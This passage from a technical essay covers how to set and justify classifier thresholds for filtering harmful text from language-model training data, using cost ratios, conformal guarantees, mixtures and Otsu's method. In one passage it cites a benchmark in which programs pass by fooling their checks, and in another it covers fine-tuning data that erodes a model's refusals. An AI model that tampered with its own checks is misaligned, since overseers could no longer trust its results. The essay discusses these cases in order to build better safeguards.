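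A worse classifier leads to a stricter threshold. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every document in the million-document corpus a score of 0.01 gets its best F1 by discarding everything. Whether a document is discarded also depends on the scores of the others in its batch. Lipton and colleagues show that an example with a probability of 0.1 is worth flagging if it has the highest score in its batch, but not if many others have scores of 0.5. Neither result would follow from a fixed view of the costs of error.

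Youden's J, a popular measure in medicine, is recall minus the false positive rate. Discarding a document raises J if *p* is above the base rate, so the best threshold for calibrated scores is the base rate. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that J makes the relative cost of a miss depend on how common the disease is. An oncologist would not consider a missed lung cancer worse in a woman than in a man just because fewer women have the disease. Likewise, adding a million cooking recipes to a corpus lowers the base rate, and therefore the threshold, but doesn't make a document about weapons more dangerous.

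| Rule | Threshold on a calibrated score | Cost of a miss, if a false removal costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best F1, if that is 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| Best F1, if that is 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Best J, if 10% of documents are harmful | 0.10 | 9 |
| Best J, if 1% are harmful | 0.01 | 99 |

The two measures also lead to different choices for the million-document corpus. Threshold B has the higher F1, while threshold A has the higher J, at 0.90 compared with 0.80. A team could defend either threshold by naming the measure it used, without saying how bad it thinks a miss is.

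The weighted score F<sub>β</sub> lets a team set the balance between misses and false removals, but β is much harder to argue about than how many times worse a miss is than a false removal. For calibrated scores, the best threshold is F<sub>β</sub> / (1 + β²). Threshold A overtakes threshold B at a β of about 5, which therefore corresponds to treating a miss as about 30 times as bad as a false removal. This ratio matches the count of documents lost.

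### Disputed costs

People will disagree about the ratio, especially when the harm is an attack that may never happen. Medicine has the same problem despite having much better data. Wynants and colleagues describe how American guidelines lowered the thresholds for preventing heart disease in 2013 and later guidelines raised them again.

Choosing a filter's threshold requires knowing roughly how much worse a miss is than a false removal. Smits argues that it is enough to know which error is worse, without an exact ratio. But the threshold is 0.17 if a miss is 5 times as bad and 0.002 if it is 500 times as bad, and a web corpus may have a great many documents that score between the two.

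It is more useful to calculate the threshold for a range of ratios and see how much changes. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism-screening models, does this for one model. The second column below adds the threshold the cost formula would give for calibrated scores.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold from the formula | Best threshold on the data | Recall | Precision |
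|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.500 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.729 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.998 | 0.412 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.410 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.410 |

Ratios of 5 and 20 give thresholds that lead to almost the same decisions, so people who disagree only about which of the two is right don't need to settle it. A ratio of 1 leads to meaningfully different decisions. The table also provides a rough check on calibration. The best thresholds are close to the formula's at low ratios but well below them at 10 and 20, so the lowest scores may be badly calibrated, or the data may contain too few low-scoring cases to tell.

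Stating the costs of error at least lets others criticize them. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* challenges a national threshold of 3%, which treats a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. It argues that one number can't suit every cancer, because the tests differ in cost and harm, and early treatment helps more in some cases than in others. Critics can make this argument because the 3% is a probability. They couldn't do the same with a threshold of 0.939 on an uncalibrated score, because it doesn't show how the two errors were weighed.

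### When harm is not additive

The cost rule treats each document separately and assumes that every miss does the same damage. Flores and colleagues list this assumption among the conditions for making decisions one at a time, and training data probably violates it. By Friedrich and colleagues' figures for image generators, an unsafe training image did roughly 17 times as much damage when unsafe images made up less than 1.2% of the training data as when they made up between 5% and 9.6%.

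The formula needs a single cost for a miss, but that cost may depend on how many harmful documents the filter leaves in the data. If many remain, removing one more does little good, so the formula gives a lenient threshold. If almost none remain, removing one more matters a lot, so the formula gives a strict threshold. Either threshold can look correct to a team that considers only small changes to it. Comparing the total costs of a lenient and a strict filter avoids this mistake.

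The harm from false removals isn't proportional to their number either. A model can probably lose a tenth of its chemistry pages without much effect, but losing the last remaining tenth would be far worse.

The evidence for text is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents from the last stage of training as their weak filter and worked about equally well. But the extra documents it removed may have been harmless, since the classifier had not flagged them.

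### Labels and effects

The formula assigns costs to labeling errors, but developers care about what the trained model can do. Rathi and Radford define filtering as removing data that improves unwanted capabilities, which differs from removing data on an unwanted subject. A document about a pathogen may teach the model nothing new, and several harmless documents may together teach it something dangerous. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier failed as part of a filter, and they suggest that future work could directly estimate which training examples improve a model's score on dangerous questions.

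Developers who can train several models at different thresholds can judge the models' results instead of individual filtering errors. If a developer states how much accuracy in chemistry and biology it would give up to remove one point of weapons knowledge, it can use the results to choose the best threshold. This method doesn't need calibrated scores, and it works even if the total harm isn't the sum of the harm from each document. Chen and colleagues had the necessary results and write that developers can choose the tradeoff to suit their purpose, but they don't give the exchange rate between accuracy and weapons knowledge that would justify a threshold of 0.939.

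## Can the error rate be guaranteed in advance?

Deriving a threshold from the harm each error does requires calibrated scores and agreement on how bad each error is. A team with neither can instead name an error rate it will accept, such as missing 1% of harmful documents, and use a labelled sample to find a threshold that achieves it. A threshold that misses 1% in the sample may miss more outside it, because it was chosen to fit that sample. Several statistical methods correct for this however bad the scorer is, but with a poor scorer the team has to discard more good text to reach its target.

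### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is the simplest of these methods:

1. Draw *n* examples at random and label them.
2. At each candidate threshold, give every example a loss, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and take the average.
3. Choose the least strict threshold for which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × average loss + B / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the target error rate and B is the largest possible loss. With 500 examples, a target of 5% and B = 1, the condition becomes (errors + 1) / 501 ≤ 0.05, which allows 24 errors. Without the correction, the team could have accepted 25.

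The extra B / (*n* + 1) covers the next document, whose label is unknown. The formula sets that document's loss to B, the maximum, so the chosen threshold is at least as strict as the one the team would have picked with all *n* + 1 labels. If the new document comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss is at most α.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists the few assumptions the argument needs, then shows how to make such methods less conservative. The labelled and new examples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss must have an upper limit and never rise as the threshold gets stricter, and the strictest setting must always meet the target. Missed harmful documents satisfy the conditions on the loss, because a stricter filter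 never misses more of them and a filter that discards everything misses none.

To control the share of *harmful* documents that the filter misses, the team has to sample only harmful documents. If it instead sampled 500 random documents from the million-document corpus, only about five would be harmful. The formula allows 24 errors, so even a filter that keeps everything would pass. The team could then guarantee that at most 5% of all documents are harmful ones that the filter missed, but this is useless because it holds for any filter when only 1% of documents are harmful.

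### How many labels it takes

For a miss rate of at most 1%, the condition is (misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.01, where *n* is the number of labeled harmful examples. Even with no misses, *n* must be at least 99. If 1% of documents are harmful, a team would have to label about 9,900 random documents to find that many.

The guarantee also holds only on average, over both the labelled sample and the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many teams each drew 99 harmful documents and set the threshold just low enough to catch them all, their filters would miss 1% of new harmful documents on average. But about 37% of the teams would have a true miss rate above 1%, and about 5% would have one above 3%. A team that filters its corpus once can't tell whether its own miss rate is one of the high ones.

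A team that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold needs about three times as many labels. The table gives the minimum number of labels for each kind of guarantee, assuming the filter catches every harmful example in the sample.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Harmful examples, average guarantee | Random documents at a 1% base rate | Harmful examples, 95% confidence | Random documents at a 1% base rate |
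|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 900 | 29 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 19 | 1,900 | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99,900 | 2,995 | 299,500 |

A threshold set with only these minimum numbers of examples is fragile. With 99 examples and no misses allowed, the lowest-scoring harmful document sets the threshold, and if that document is odd or mislabelled, the filter may discard a huge amount of good text. With 999 examples, the average guarantee allows nine misses, so a few odd documents do less damage.

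Searching for harmful examples only among documents that already score highly finds them much faster, but it leaves out the low-scoring ones that the filter is most likely to miss, so the guarantee no longer holds. A multi-stage filter has a similar problem. If O'Brien and colleagues had sampled only the documents that reached their biology classifier, a guarantee would not have covered the dangerous documents that their keyword list had missed.

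In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the threshold depend less on the particular sample in a related problem, deciding which of a language model's answers to release. Their methods divide the labelled examples into batches, then resample or randomly reweight the examples within each batch. Random reweighting gave the most stable thresholds. But the correction in the formula then depends on the number of batches instead of the number of examples. Splitting 500 examples into 50 batches raises the correction from 0.2% to about 2%, which rules out a 1% target and makes batching a poor fit for rare, serious harms.

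### Why precision is harder

Conformal risk control doesn't work for precision, because precision can go up and down as the threshold moves. Suppose the four highest-scoring documents are, in order, acceptable, harmful, harmful and acceptable. Removing one gives a precision of 0%, removing two gives 50%, removing three gives 67%, and removing four gives 50% again. Angelopoulos (2026) writes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the method can fail "arbitrarily badly" when the error rate moves like this.

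#### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The team lists its thresholds in advance and assumes that each one has an error rate above α. It then looks for thresholds where the labelled data make that assumption implausible, as measured by a p-value. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple version:

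p = e<sup>−2*m*(α − observed error rate)²</sup>

where *m* is the number of labelled examples. If the observed error rate is above α, p is 1.

Suppose a team wants at least half of its removals to be correct. It labels 200 of the documents that the lenient threshold B would remove and finds that 76 of them, or 38%, are acceptable. The p-value is e<sup>−2 × 200 × 0.12²</sup>, or about 0.003. If the team is testing ten thresholds and accepts a 10% risk of approving a bad one, each threshold needs a p-value of at most 0.01, so B passes. If the team wanted at least 60% of its removals to be correct, B would fail, even though 62% of the removals in the sample are correct. At the same observed rate, B would need about 5,800 labels to pass.

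The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of thresholds, so each test becomes stricter as the list of candidates grows. The team can avoid this by ordering the thresholds in advance, testing each at the full 10%, and stopping at the first failure. For precision, the natural order starts with the most lenient threshold. But that threshold may remove so few labelled documents that it fails for lack of data, and the search ends immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also describe a version with several starting points.

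If the permitted risk is 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that all the thresholds the method returns meet the target. The team can then choose any of them, even by using the same data again. The team can also limit several error rates at once, such as the rates of misses and false removals. The method may return no threshold, which is the correct result if the data doesn't support one.

The choice of p-value greatly affects how many harmful examples are needed to show that errors are rare. If the filter catches every harmful example in the test, confirming a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes almost 15,000 examples with the simple formula above, but only 299 with the sharper p-value that Angelopoulos and colleagues use.

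#### A guarantee for the selected set

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, control the false discovery rate, which for a filter is the expected share of removed documents that were acceptable. Their method, conformal selection, suits a team with one fixed batch of documents to filter. When the labels are simply harmful or acceptable, it amounts to estimating the false discovery rate at each threshold:

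estimated rate = *N* × (acceptable labelled documents above the threshold + 1) / (*n* + 1) / documents above the threshold

*N* is the size of the corpus, and *n* is the number of randomly sampled labeled documents, including both harmful and acceptable ones. The team uses the strictest threshold at which the estimate is no higher than the team's target, because that threshold removes the most documents.

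In the million-document corpus, threshold B removes 12,950 documents. If the team labelled 9,999 random documents, about 49 acceptable ones would score above B. With one added to each count, the estimated share of removed documents that are acceptable would be 1,000,000 × 50 / 10,000 / 12,950, or 39%, close to the true 38%. B would therefore meet a target of 40% but not 30%. Here too the guarantee holds only on average.

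Jin and Candès also show why a reliable classifier doesn't guarantee a reliable selection. They applied a standard conformal method, whose predictions covered the truth 90% of the time, to a set of molecules of which 3% were active against HIV. About 80% of the molecules it selected as active were inactive. Raising the coverage to 99% still left more than 35% of the selections wrong. The coverage was an average over all the molecules, most of which the method never selected. A training filter has the same problem when the content it looks for is rare.

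The method can be reversed to limit the share of harmful documents among those the filter keeps. But if 1% of all the documents are harmful, a filter that removes nothing would meet a target as low as 1%.

#### An average guarantee for precision

In his 2026 paper, Angelopoulos extends the average guarantee to error rates that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, provided that the threshold is stable, meaning that adding or removing one labelled example hardly changes the errors. The true error rate can then exceed the target only slightly. In a test on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the classifier was meant to answer only when it was confident enough to be right 90% of the time. With 1,000 labelled examples, the estimated excess was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction for this excess and slightly above 90% with one. Learn-then-Test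 set a much more cautious threshold, so the classifier answered less often. The correction relies on an estimate from resampled data, and Angelopoulos leaves proving that the estimate is reliable to future work.

| Method | Suitable for | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Recall | The target holds on average over possible samples |
| Learn-then-Test | Recall, precision or both | The target holds with a chosen probability, such as 90% |
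| Conformal selection | Precision in one batch | The target holds on average over possible samples and batches |
| Conformal risk control with a stability correction | Precision | The target holds on average, if the correction is large enough |

Learn-then-Test is usually the better choice for a filter that removes weapons text, because the team will train on only one dataset, and a guarantee on the error rate averaged over all the datasets it might have had is of no use to it.

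### Calibrating a filter for generated data

Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering with Confidence*, used conformal methods to filter actual training data. They wanted to enlarge small datasets with generated examples without letting in too many bad ones. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano wrote five additional sentences for each of 853 descriptions of medical symptoms. A cheap judge, Gemini-2.5-flash, scored all 4,265 results, and a more expensive one, Gemini-2.5-pro, scored 500 of them. Wu and colleagues then set the threshold on the cheap score so that, for about 90% of descriptions, no sentence that passed would have a score below 0.5 from the expensive judge. (Their printed formula allows one such sentence per description, although they give the allowance as zero.)

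Each description has its own threshold, based on how the judges had scored similar descriptions. This makes the guarantee approximate, because exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without further assumptions.

Experiments compared this filter with using no generated data, using all of it, and keeping whatever the cheap judge scored above 0.5. On three text-classification tasks, the filter improved precision, recall and F1 by up to three percentage points over using no generated data. Every version of the training set had the same number of documents, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain.

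Results vary more for tables of numerical data, where the task was to detect a rare category. Each figure is the F1 score of the trained classifier.

| Dataset | No generated data | All generated data | Fixed filter | Calibrated filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 0.139 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.711 | 0.807 |
| Handwritten sevens | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.896 |
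| Heart attack complications | 0.033 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.211 |

The gains of up to 40 points cited in the paper's summary must refer to thyroid disease. Nearly all of that improvement came from adding generated data, even without filtering, and the calibrated filter contributed only the last few points. The calibrated filter helped most clearly on credit card fraud, where unfiltered data did harm and the fixed filter barely helped.

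In an experiment with pictures of arctic foxes and toucans, a single conformal threshold for the whole dataset gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 78.6% with no generated pictures, 80.4% with a fixed filter and 82.3% with a separate threshold for each picture. The ranking is uncertain because these are averages over five noisy runs and the training sets ranged from about 170 to 3,600 pictures. The single threshold had the more straightforward guarantee but the lowest accuracy. The benefit seems to have come from adapting the threshold to each example rather than from the guarantee. Wu and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a fixed threshold might just as well be chosen on held-out data.

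The method also leaves one threshold to be chosen in the usual way. In the text experiments, the team decided that a score of 0.5 from the expensive judge was good enough. In the picture experiment, the team used validation data to choose the equivalent value from four options.

### When no threshold qualifies

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to label data, so a limit on the judge's errors would be useful. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had a judge decide whether answers to factual questions were correct, and accepted a verdict only if the judge's uncertainty was below a threshold. Otherwise the judge searched the web and tried again, and a second threshold applied to the new verdict. They calibrated both thresholds on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In all 32 combinations of dataset, judge and answering model, the average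 error rate stayed at or below the target.

The judges often met a strict error limit by accepting very few verdicts. With a limit of 5%, no combination accepted more than 21% of verdicts, and many accepted fewer than 1%. With a limit of 20%, the share accepted ranged from 14% to 100%. A team that used such a judge to label training data could therefore end up with accurate labels for only the easiest examples.

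The proof also covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main results come from searching for the pair that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and report a version with a Bonferroni correction. Their tests suggest that the search did little harm in practice, but the uncorrected version lacks the guarantee claimed in the paper's title.

Some targets are out of reach for any method that doesn't discard a lot of data. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Suppose that a share μ of examples is bad and the team wants at most a share α of the kept examples to be bad. If every discarded example were bad, which is the best possible case, the filter would still have to discard at least

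(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In one of Kotte's tests, a model that extracts names from text had an error rate of 24%. To reach 10%, it had to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. In preference data, people disagreed with 31% of the labels that the older Skywork reward model had approved. Reducing that to 10% would mean discarding at least 23% of the pairs, even with a perfect scorer. For a web corpus in which 1% of documents are harmful, the minimum share to discard is below 1%, so the scarcity of labelled harmful examples is a much bigger obstacle.

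Real scorers do worse than the minimum. Kotte tested 716 combinations of models, datasets, scores and targets. At strict targets, three statistical methods could certify only 51, 72 and 80 of them. The best method used the data more efficiently, but no method can make up for a score that ranks good and bad examples poorly.

### What a guarantee leaves out

All these methods assume that the labelled examples and the data to be filtered come from the same distribution. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. This was a harsh test, because the base error rate was already above the target. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, many of the retrieved pages had changed, but the error rates stayed below their targets.

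A team filtering a fixed corpus can make the assumption true by drawing its labelled sample at random from that corpus, which a team running a judge on future questions cannot do. Neither Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents nor O'Brien and colleagues' validation set would have qualified as such a sample. A new web crawl needs a new sample, even if the classifier stays the same.

Random sampling doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose the labeller recognises 90% of harmful documents and the filter misses 1% of those. If the filter also misses all the other 10%, the real miss rate is 10.9%. This is a serious risk when the labeller and the filter are both language models, because they may miss the same documents. In *Filtering with Confidence*, the guarantee for the text experiments is about agreement with Gemini-2.5-pro, whether or not Gemini is right.

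An overall limit can also hide large differences in miss rate between subgroups. If documents in one language make up 5% of the harmful text, a filter could miss 20% of them, catch everything else and still have a miss rate of 1%. A separate guarantee for each language would need at least 99 harmful examples per language. Angelopoulos gives a method that covers several overlapping groups, which he tested on predictions of reoffending with groups defined by race and sex. But it corrects the average bias of predictions rather than a filter's misses, and its guarantee is looser for rarer groups.

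Even a valid guarantee covers only the labels. A miss rate of 1% would leave 100 harmful documents in the million-document corpus, and the calculation can't show what a model would learn from them. To apply the same statistics to the model's behaviour, a team would have to treat each training run as one example. To confirm with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of runs produce a dangerous model, the team would need at least 59 runs, all of them safe.

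## Can a pipeline manage without labels or without a hard threshold?

Statistical guarantees require labelled examples, and harmful ones take a lot of work to find when they are rare. Some methods avoid this work by calculating a threshold from unlabelled scores. Others keep the flagged examples and do something milder than discarding them. Nearly all of these methods still require the team to choose a number, though it is sometimes easier to justify.

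### Thresholds from unlabelled scores

Two people can easily disagree about where the dip in a histogram is, especially if they bin the scores differently. Gaussian mixtures and Otsu's method replace this judgement with a calculation.

#### Gaussian mixtures

A two-component Gaussian mixture treats the scores as a blend of two bell curves, one for unwanted examples and one for acceptable ones:

density(*s*) = π × N<sub>unwanted</sub>(*s*) + (1 − π) × N<sub>acceptable</sub>(*s*)

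Here π is the share of unwanted examples, and each curve N has its own mean and standard deviation. A program starts with a rough guess at these five numbers and repeats two steps until they settle:

1. For each score, calculate the probability that it came from each curve.
2. Re-estimate the share, mean and standard deviation of each curve, counting each score in proportion to those probabilities.

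The fitted curves can be used to estimate how many errors any threshold would make, which a histogram can't do when the humps overlap. For example, if the curve for unwanted examples has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.64 should miss about 5% of them.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tried this on cases where a task looks successful only because something has interfered with the checks. In one of their datasets, short programs try to protect or steal a diamond, and three checks report whether it is still there. Some programs remove the diamond and fool all three checks. They fitted a mixture to the scores of programs that had passed every check, and aimed for a threshold that would miss 5% of the programs that fooled the checks. With their two best scorers, the thresholds missed 3.8% and 3.5%.

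That is close for a method without labels, but at least a fifth of the programs that passed were fakes, far more than the share of harmful documents in most web corpora. A filter can also hit the target and still discard many genuine successes. With the better scorer, a genuine success outscored a fake 93% of the time. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that missed 3.8% of the fakes would discard about 38% of the genuine successes.

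#### Otsu's method

Nobuyuki Otsu published a simpler method in 1979, and it became a standard way to separate the dark and light pixels of an image. It tries every possible cutoff, splits the scores into two groups, and calculates

separation = share below × share above × (mean above − mean below)²

The method chooses the cutoff with the largest separation. *Fast OTSU Thresholding Using Bisection Method* (2025) explains that this is the same as making the scores within each group as similar as possible. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, a cutoff between 0.3 and 0.8 gives a separation of 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.2)², or about 0.10, while a cutoff between 0.2 and 0.3 gives about 0.06.

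Otsu's method assumes that two groups exist, and it will split almost any set of scores. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses it to set a new threshold for each batch of inputs, separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A data filter that did this would discard part of every batch, even batches with nothing wrong in them.

#### Rare examples and extra clusters

Otsu's method can fail badly when unwanted examples are rare, even if the scorer is excellent. Suppose the harmful 1% of the million-document corpus scores around 0.8, the rest scores around 0.3, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold near 0.55 would separate the groups almost perfectly. But the harmful group is so small that splitting it off gives a separation of only about 0.0025, while cutting through the middle of the acceptable documents gives 0.0071. Otsu's method would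 therefore choose a threshold of about 0.31 and discard about 457,000 documents to remove 10,000 harmful ones.

A mixture could handle this example because the scores follow perfect bell curves, but real scores rarely do. If the acceptable scores have a long tail, the program may fit the data better by using its second curve for the tail instead of the harmful 1%. The threshold then separates ordinary acceptable documents from slightly unusual ones.

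Roger and colleagues warn that extra clusters cause a similar problem. If recipes score around 0.1, chemistry lessons around 0.5 and weapons text around 0.9, a method that sorts text into two groups may put the chemistry lessons with the weapons text. Using three groups would help, but someone would then have to decide which to discard.

In *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed unhelpful tokens from fine-tuning data. They grouped tokens by relevance with a version of Otsu's method that allows several groups. The least relevant group consisted mostly of symbols that stand for spaces, so they discarded the second least relevant group instead. For two other scores, whose distributions looked different, they used a rule based on quartiles and a fixed cutoff of 95%. The relevance threshold was set automatically, but the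 researchers looked at the distributions to decide which rule to use for each score.

The choice of rule can matter a lot. *Random Indexing for Image Change Detection* (2026) applied both methods to the same scores for how much a landscape had changed between two dates. Otsu's method was 91% accurate and the mixture 62%. Many areas had not changed at all, so their scores formed a sharp spike near zero, which a bell curve fits badly. Safety scores for web pages may well form a similar spike, since most pages are obviously harmless.

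Most of the label-free rules that *FineWeb2* compares translate an English threshold into other languages, so someone still has to choose a good English threshold first.

#### Is there anything to remove?

A filter can guard against splitting clean data by checking whether two curves fit the scores much better than one. *RoboDrop* (2026), a method for filtering robot demonstrations, makes this comparison with a standard statistical criterion that penalises the extra curve. If one curve is enough, it keeps every demonstration. Otherwise, it removes those whose probability of belonging to the worse group is above a cutoff, which the user still has to choose.

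*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to protect models that customers fine-tune on their own data. It estimates how much each example would push the model away from refusing harmful requests, and uses that estimate as the example's score. If two curves fit the scores much better than one, the threshold is the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, this removes about 2% of the examples, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

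GradShield mostly avoids removing data needlessly by fine-tuning on all the data first and filtering only if the resulting model fails a safety test. If a filtered model still fails, GradShield refits the curves to the remaining data and lowers the threshold. It raises the threshold if the model is safe but no longer useful enough. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

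| Harmful share of the data | No filter | One threshold search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | – |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | – |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

The first threshold failed almost completely when 90% of the data was harmful. Without the safety test, nobody would have known that it needed correcting. The experiments don't cover datasets where harmful examples are very rare. Even in the main tests, about 9% of the data was harmful.

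This method needs no labels for the customer's data, but it needs a trusted safety test and minimum scores for safety and usefulness. These minimums are easier to justify than a cutoff on an obscure score because they describe how the model behaves. Testing behaviour is practical here because each fine-tuning run is short, unlike pretraining.

#### Planting mistakes on purpose

A team can also create its own reference examples. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong labels in medical images by tracking a model's predictions during training. An image gets a low score if its label keeps differing from the model's predictions.

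To find a threshold, they give some images a meaningless label, such as "other lesions". With *N* images in *K* real classes, they relabel *N* / (*K* + 1) of them, so that the false class is about as large as the others. Their skin dataset has 10,015 images in seven classes, so they relabel about 1,250. They then train the model, average the scores of the relabeled images, and flag every image that scores below that average.

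Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is "partly heuristic". Planting mistakes adapts the threshold to the dataset, but using their average score is still arbitrary. If real and planted mistakes had the same symmetrical distribution of scores, the filter would catch only half of the real ones. A threshold that catches 95% of the planted mistakes would have a clearer meaning, although the team would have to justify choosing 95%.

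The same idea could work for a safety filter. A team could add known harmful documents to a corpus, score everything, and set the threshold to catch most of the planted documents. This would measure recall only for harmful text that resembles the planted documents, so a team that planted scientific papers would learn little about how well the filter catches harmful forum posts.

### Giving examples different weights

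Instead of discarding an example, a team can reduce its influence on training, as OpenAI did in reverse when it gave extra weight to underrepresented images for DALL·E 2. A common way to turn a score into a weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*k* × (score − *t*)</sup>)

With *t* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, an example scored 0.4 gets a weight of 0.73 and one scored 0.6 gets 0.27, so a small error in the score has only a small effect. But *t* is still a threshold of sorts, and the team also has to choose *k*. As *k* grows, the formula approaches a hard cutoff.

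Partial weights also aren't always better in theory. If an example's benefit and harm are both proportional to its weight, the best weight is 1 when the benefit is larger and 0 when the harm is larger. Partial weights make sense when the benefit or harm isn't proportional to the weight, for example because a model learns less from each additional example of the same kind.

These methods suit preference data best, where a wrong label is usually unhelpful but not dangerous. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose reward margin would change sharply after a small change to the model. Mislabelled pairs are more common among these. The paper tests the method on data with 20% of the labels flipped at random, but warns that the ranking of pairs does not estimate their quality.

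Partial weights are poorly suited to text about weapons. A dangerous document with a weight of 0.27 stays in the training data, and a model trained on it several times may learn most of what it contains.

Some methods combine soft labels with a hard cutoff. David and Weinshall (2026), in *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model*, train image classifiers with very few labels. For each unlabelled image, they estimate a probability for every class and train on all the probabilities rather than only the most likely class. But they first exclude images whose probabilities are too evenly spread. To set the cutoff, they plot how evenly the probabilities are spread across images and choose the valley between the two humps, with a fallback rule if there is only one hump.

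### Reviewing the uncertain middle

A pipeline can use two thresholds and send everything between them to a better judge. In the million-document corpus, a team could discard whatever scores above the lenient threshold B, keep whatever scores below the strict threshold A, and have people check the rest. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the results would be:

| | A alone | B alone | Review between A and B |
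|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 9,500 | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Acceptable documents removed | 49,500 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Documents reviewed | 0 | 0 | 46,050 |

This combines the recall of A with the false positive rate of B. At one minute per document, the review would take about 770 hours, which a well-funded team could manage. It would also produce the labels that are most useful for checking the thresholds.

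Human review is much less practical for a full web corpus. In O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data alone, about 2.6 million documents fell between the two thresholds, and one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read them. A larger language model could review them instead, but when Chen and colleagues added a prompted model as a second step, their filter no longer reduced weapons knowledge.

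The width of the middle band doesn't have to be arbitrary. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap model accepts the documents it scores highly and an expensive one judges the rest. The system estimates the cheap model's error rate in each range of scores from a small labelled sample, and counts the unlabelled documents in each range. It then chooses the threshold that meets an accuracy target with the least use of the expensive model. This replaces an arbitrary cutoff with a target that people can discuss, but it requires labels again.

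### Training on good and bad text

Conditional training keeps all the text and marks which parts are bad. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) put a "good" marker before each sentence or line of code whose reward reached a threshold, and a "bad" marker before the others. The model learned to predict both kinds of text. To get good text from the trained model, they started each prompt with the "good" marker.

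Conditional training was compared with filtering, in which the model trained about four times on the best-scoring 25% of documents. Of all the methods tested, conditional training gave the best tradeoff between good behaviour and general ability, and it reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten.

This important early result doesn't show that marking text works better than discarding it at the same threshold. Filtering scored whole documents, while conditional training scored sentences or lines, and each method had its own threshold. For toxicity, the thresholds were 0.00078 for filtering and 0.00056 for conditional training. For personal data and badly formatted Python code, the conditional training threshold was zero, so apparently a single violation was enough for text to be marked "bad". Zero is a natural cutoff for a count of violations, but toxicity scores have no equivalent.

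Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), varies the threshold for both filtering and conditional training. A stricter threshold leaves less data after filtering, while in conditional training it only changes some markers from good to bad. The model can still learn grammar and facts from a sentence with the wrong marker, so a strict threshold should do less damage in conditional training. The thesis does report some loss of ability from conditional training, measured against text written by GPT-3. It suggests that the measurement may be partly responsible, because GPT-3's text contains no markers.

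Maini and colleagues mark potentially unsafe passages with a similar tag. When their model generates text, a search procedure steers it away from continuations likely to lead to the tag. As with Korbak and colleagues' markers, the model still learns from the unsafe text, and anyone who can run it without the steering may be able to extract that text.

### Changing or adding text

A pipeline can also act on part of a document, as Rathi and Radford do when they hide individual tokens, or rewrite the document. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite unsafe web pages to explain the danger or history behind their content. They also turned pages with the two highest harm scores into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Together with filtering and tagging, these changes lowered the success rate of attacks on their model from 38.8% to 8.4%.

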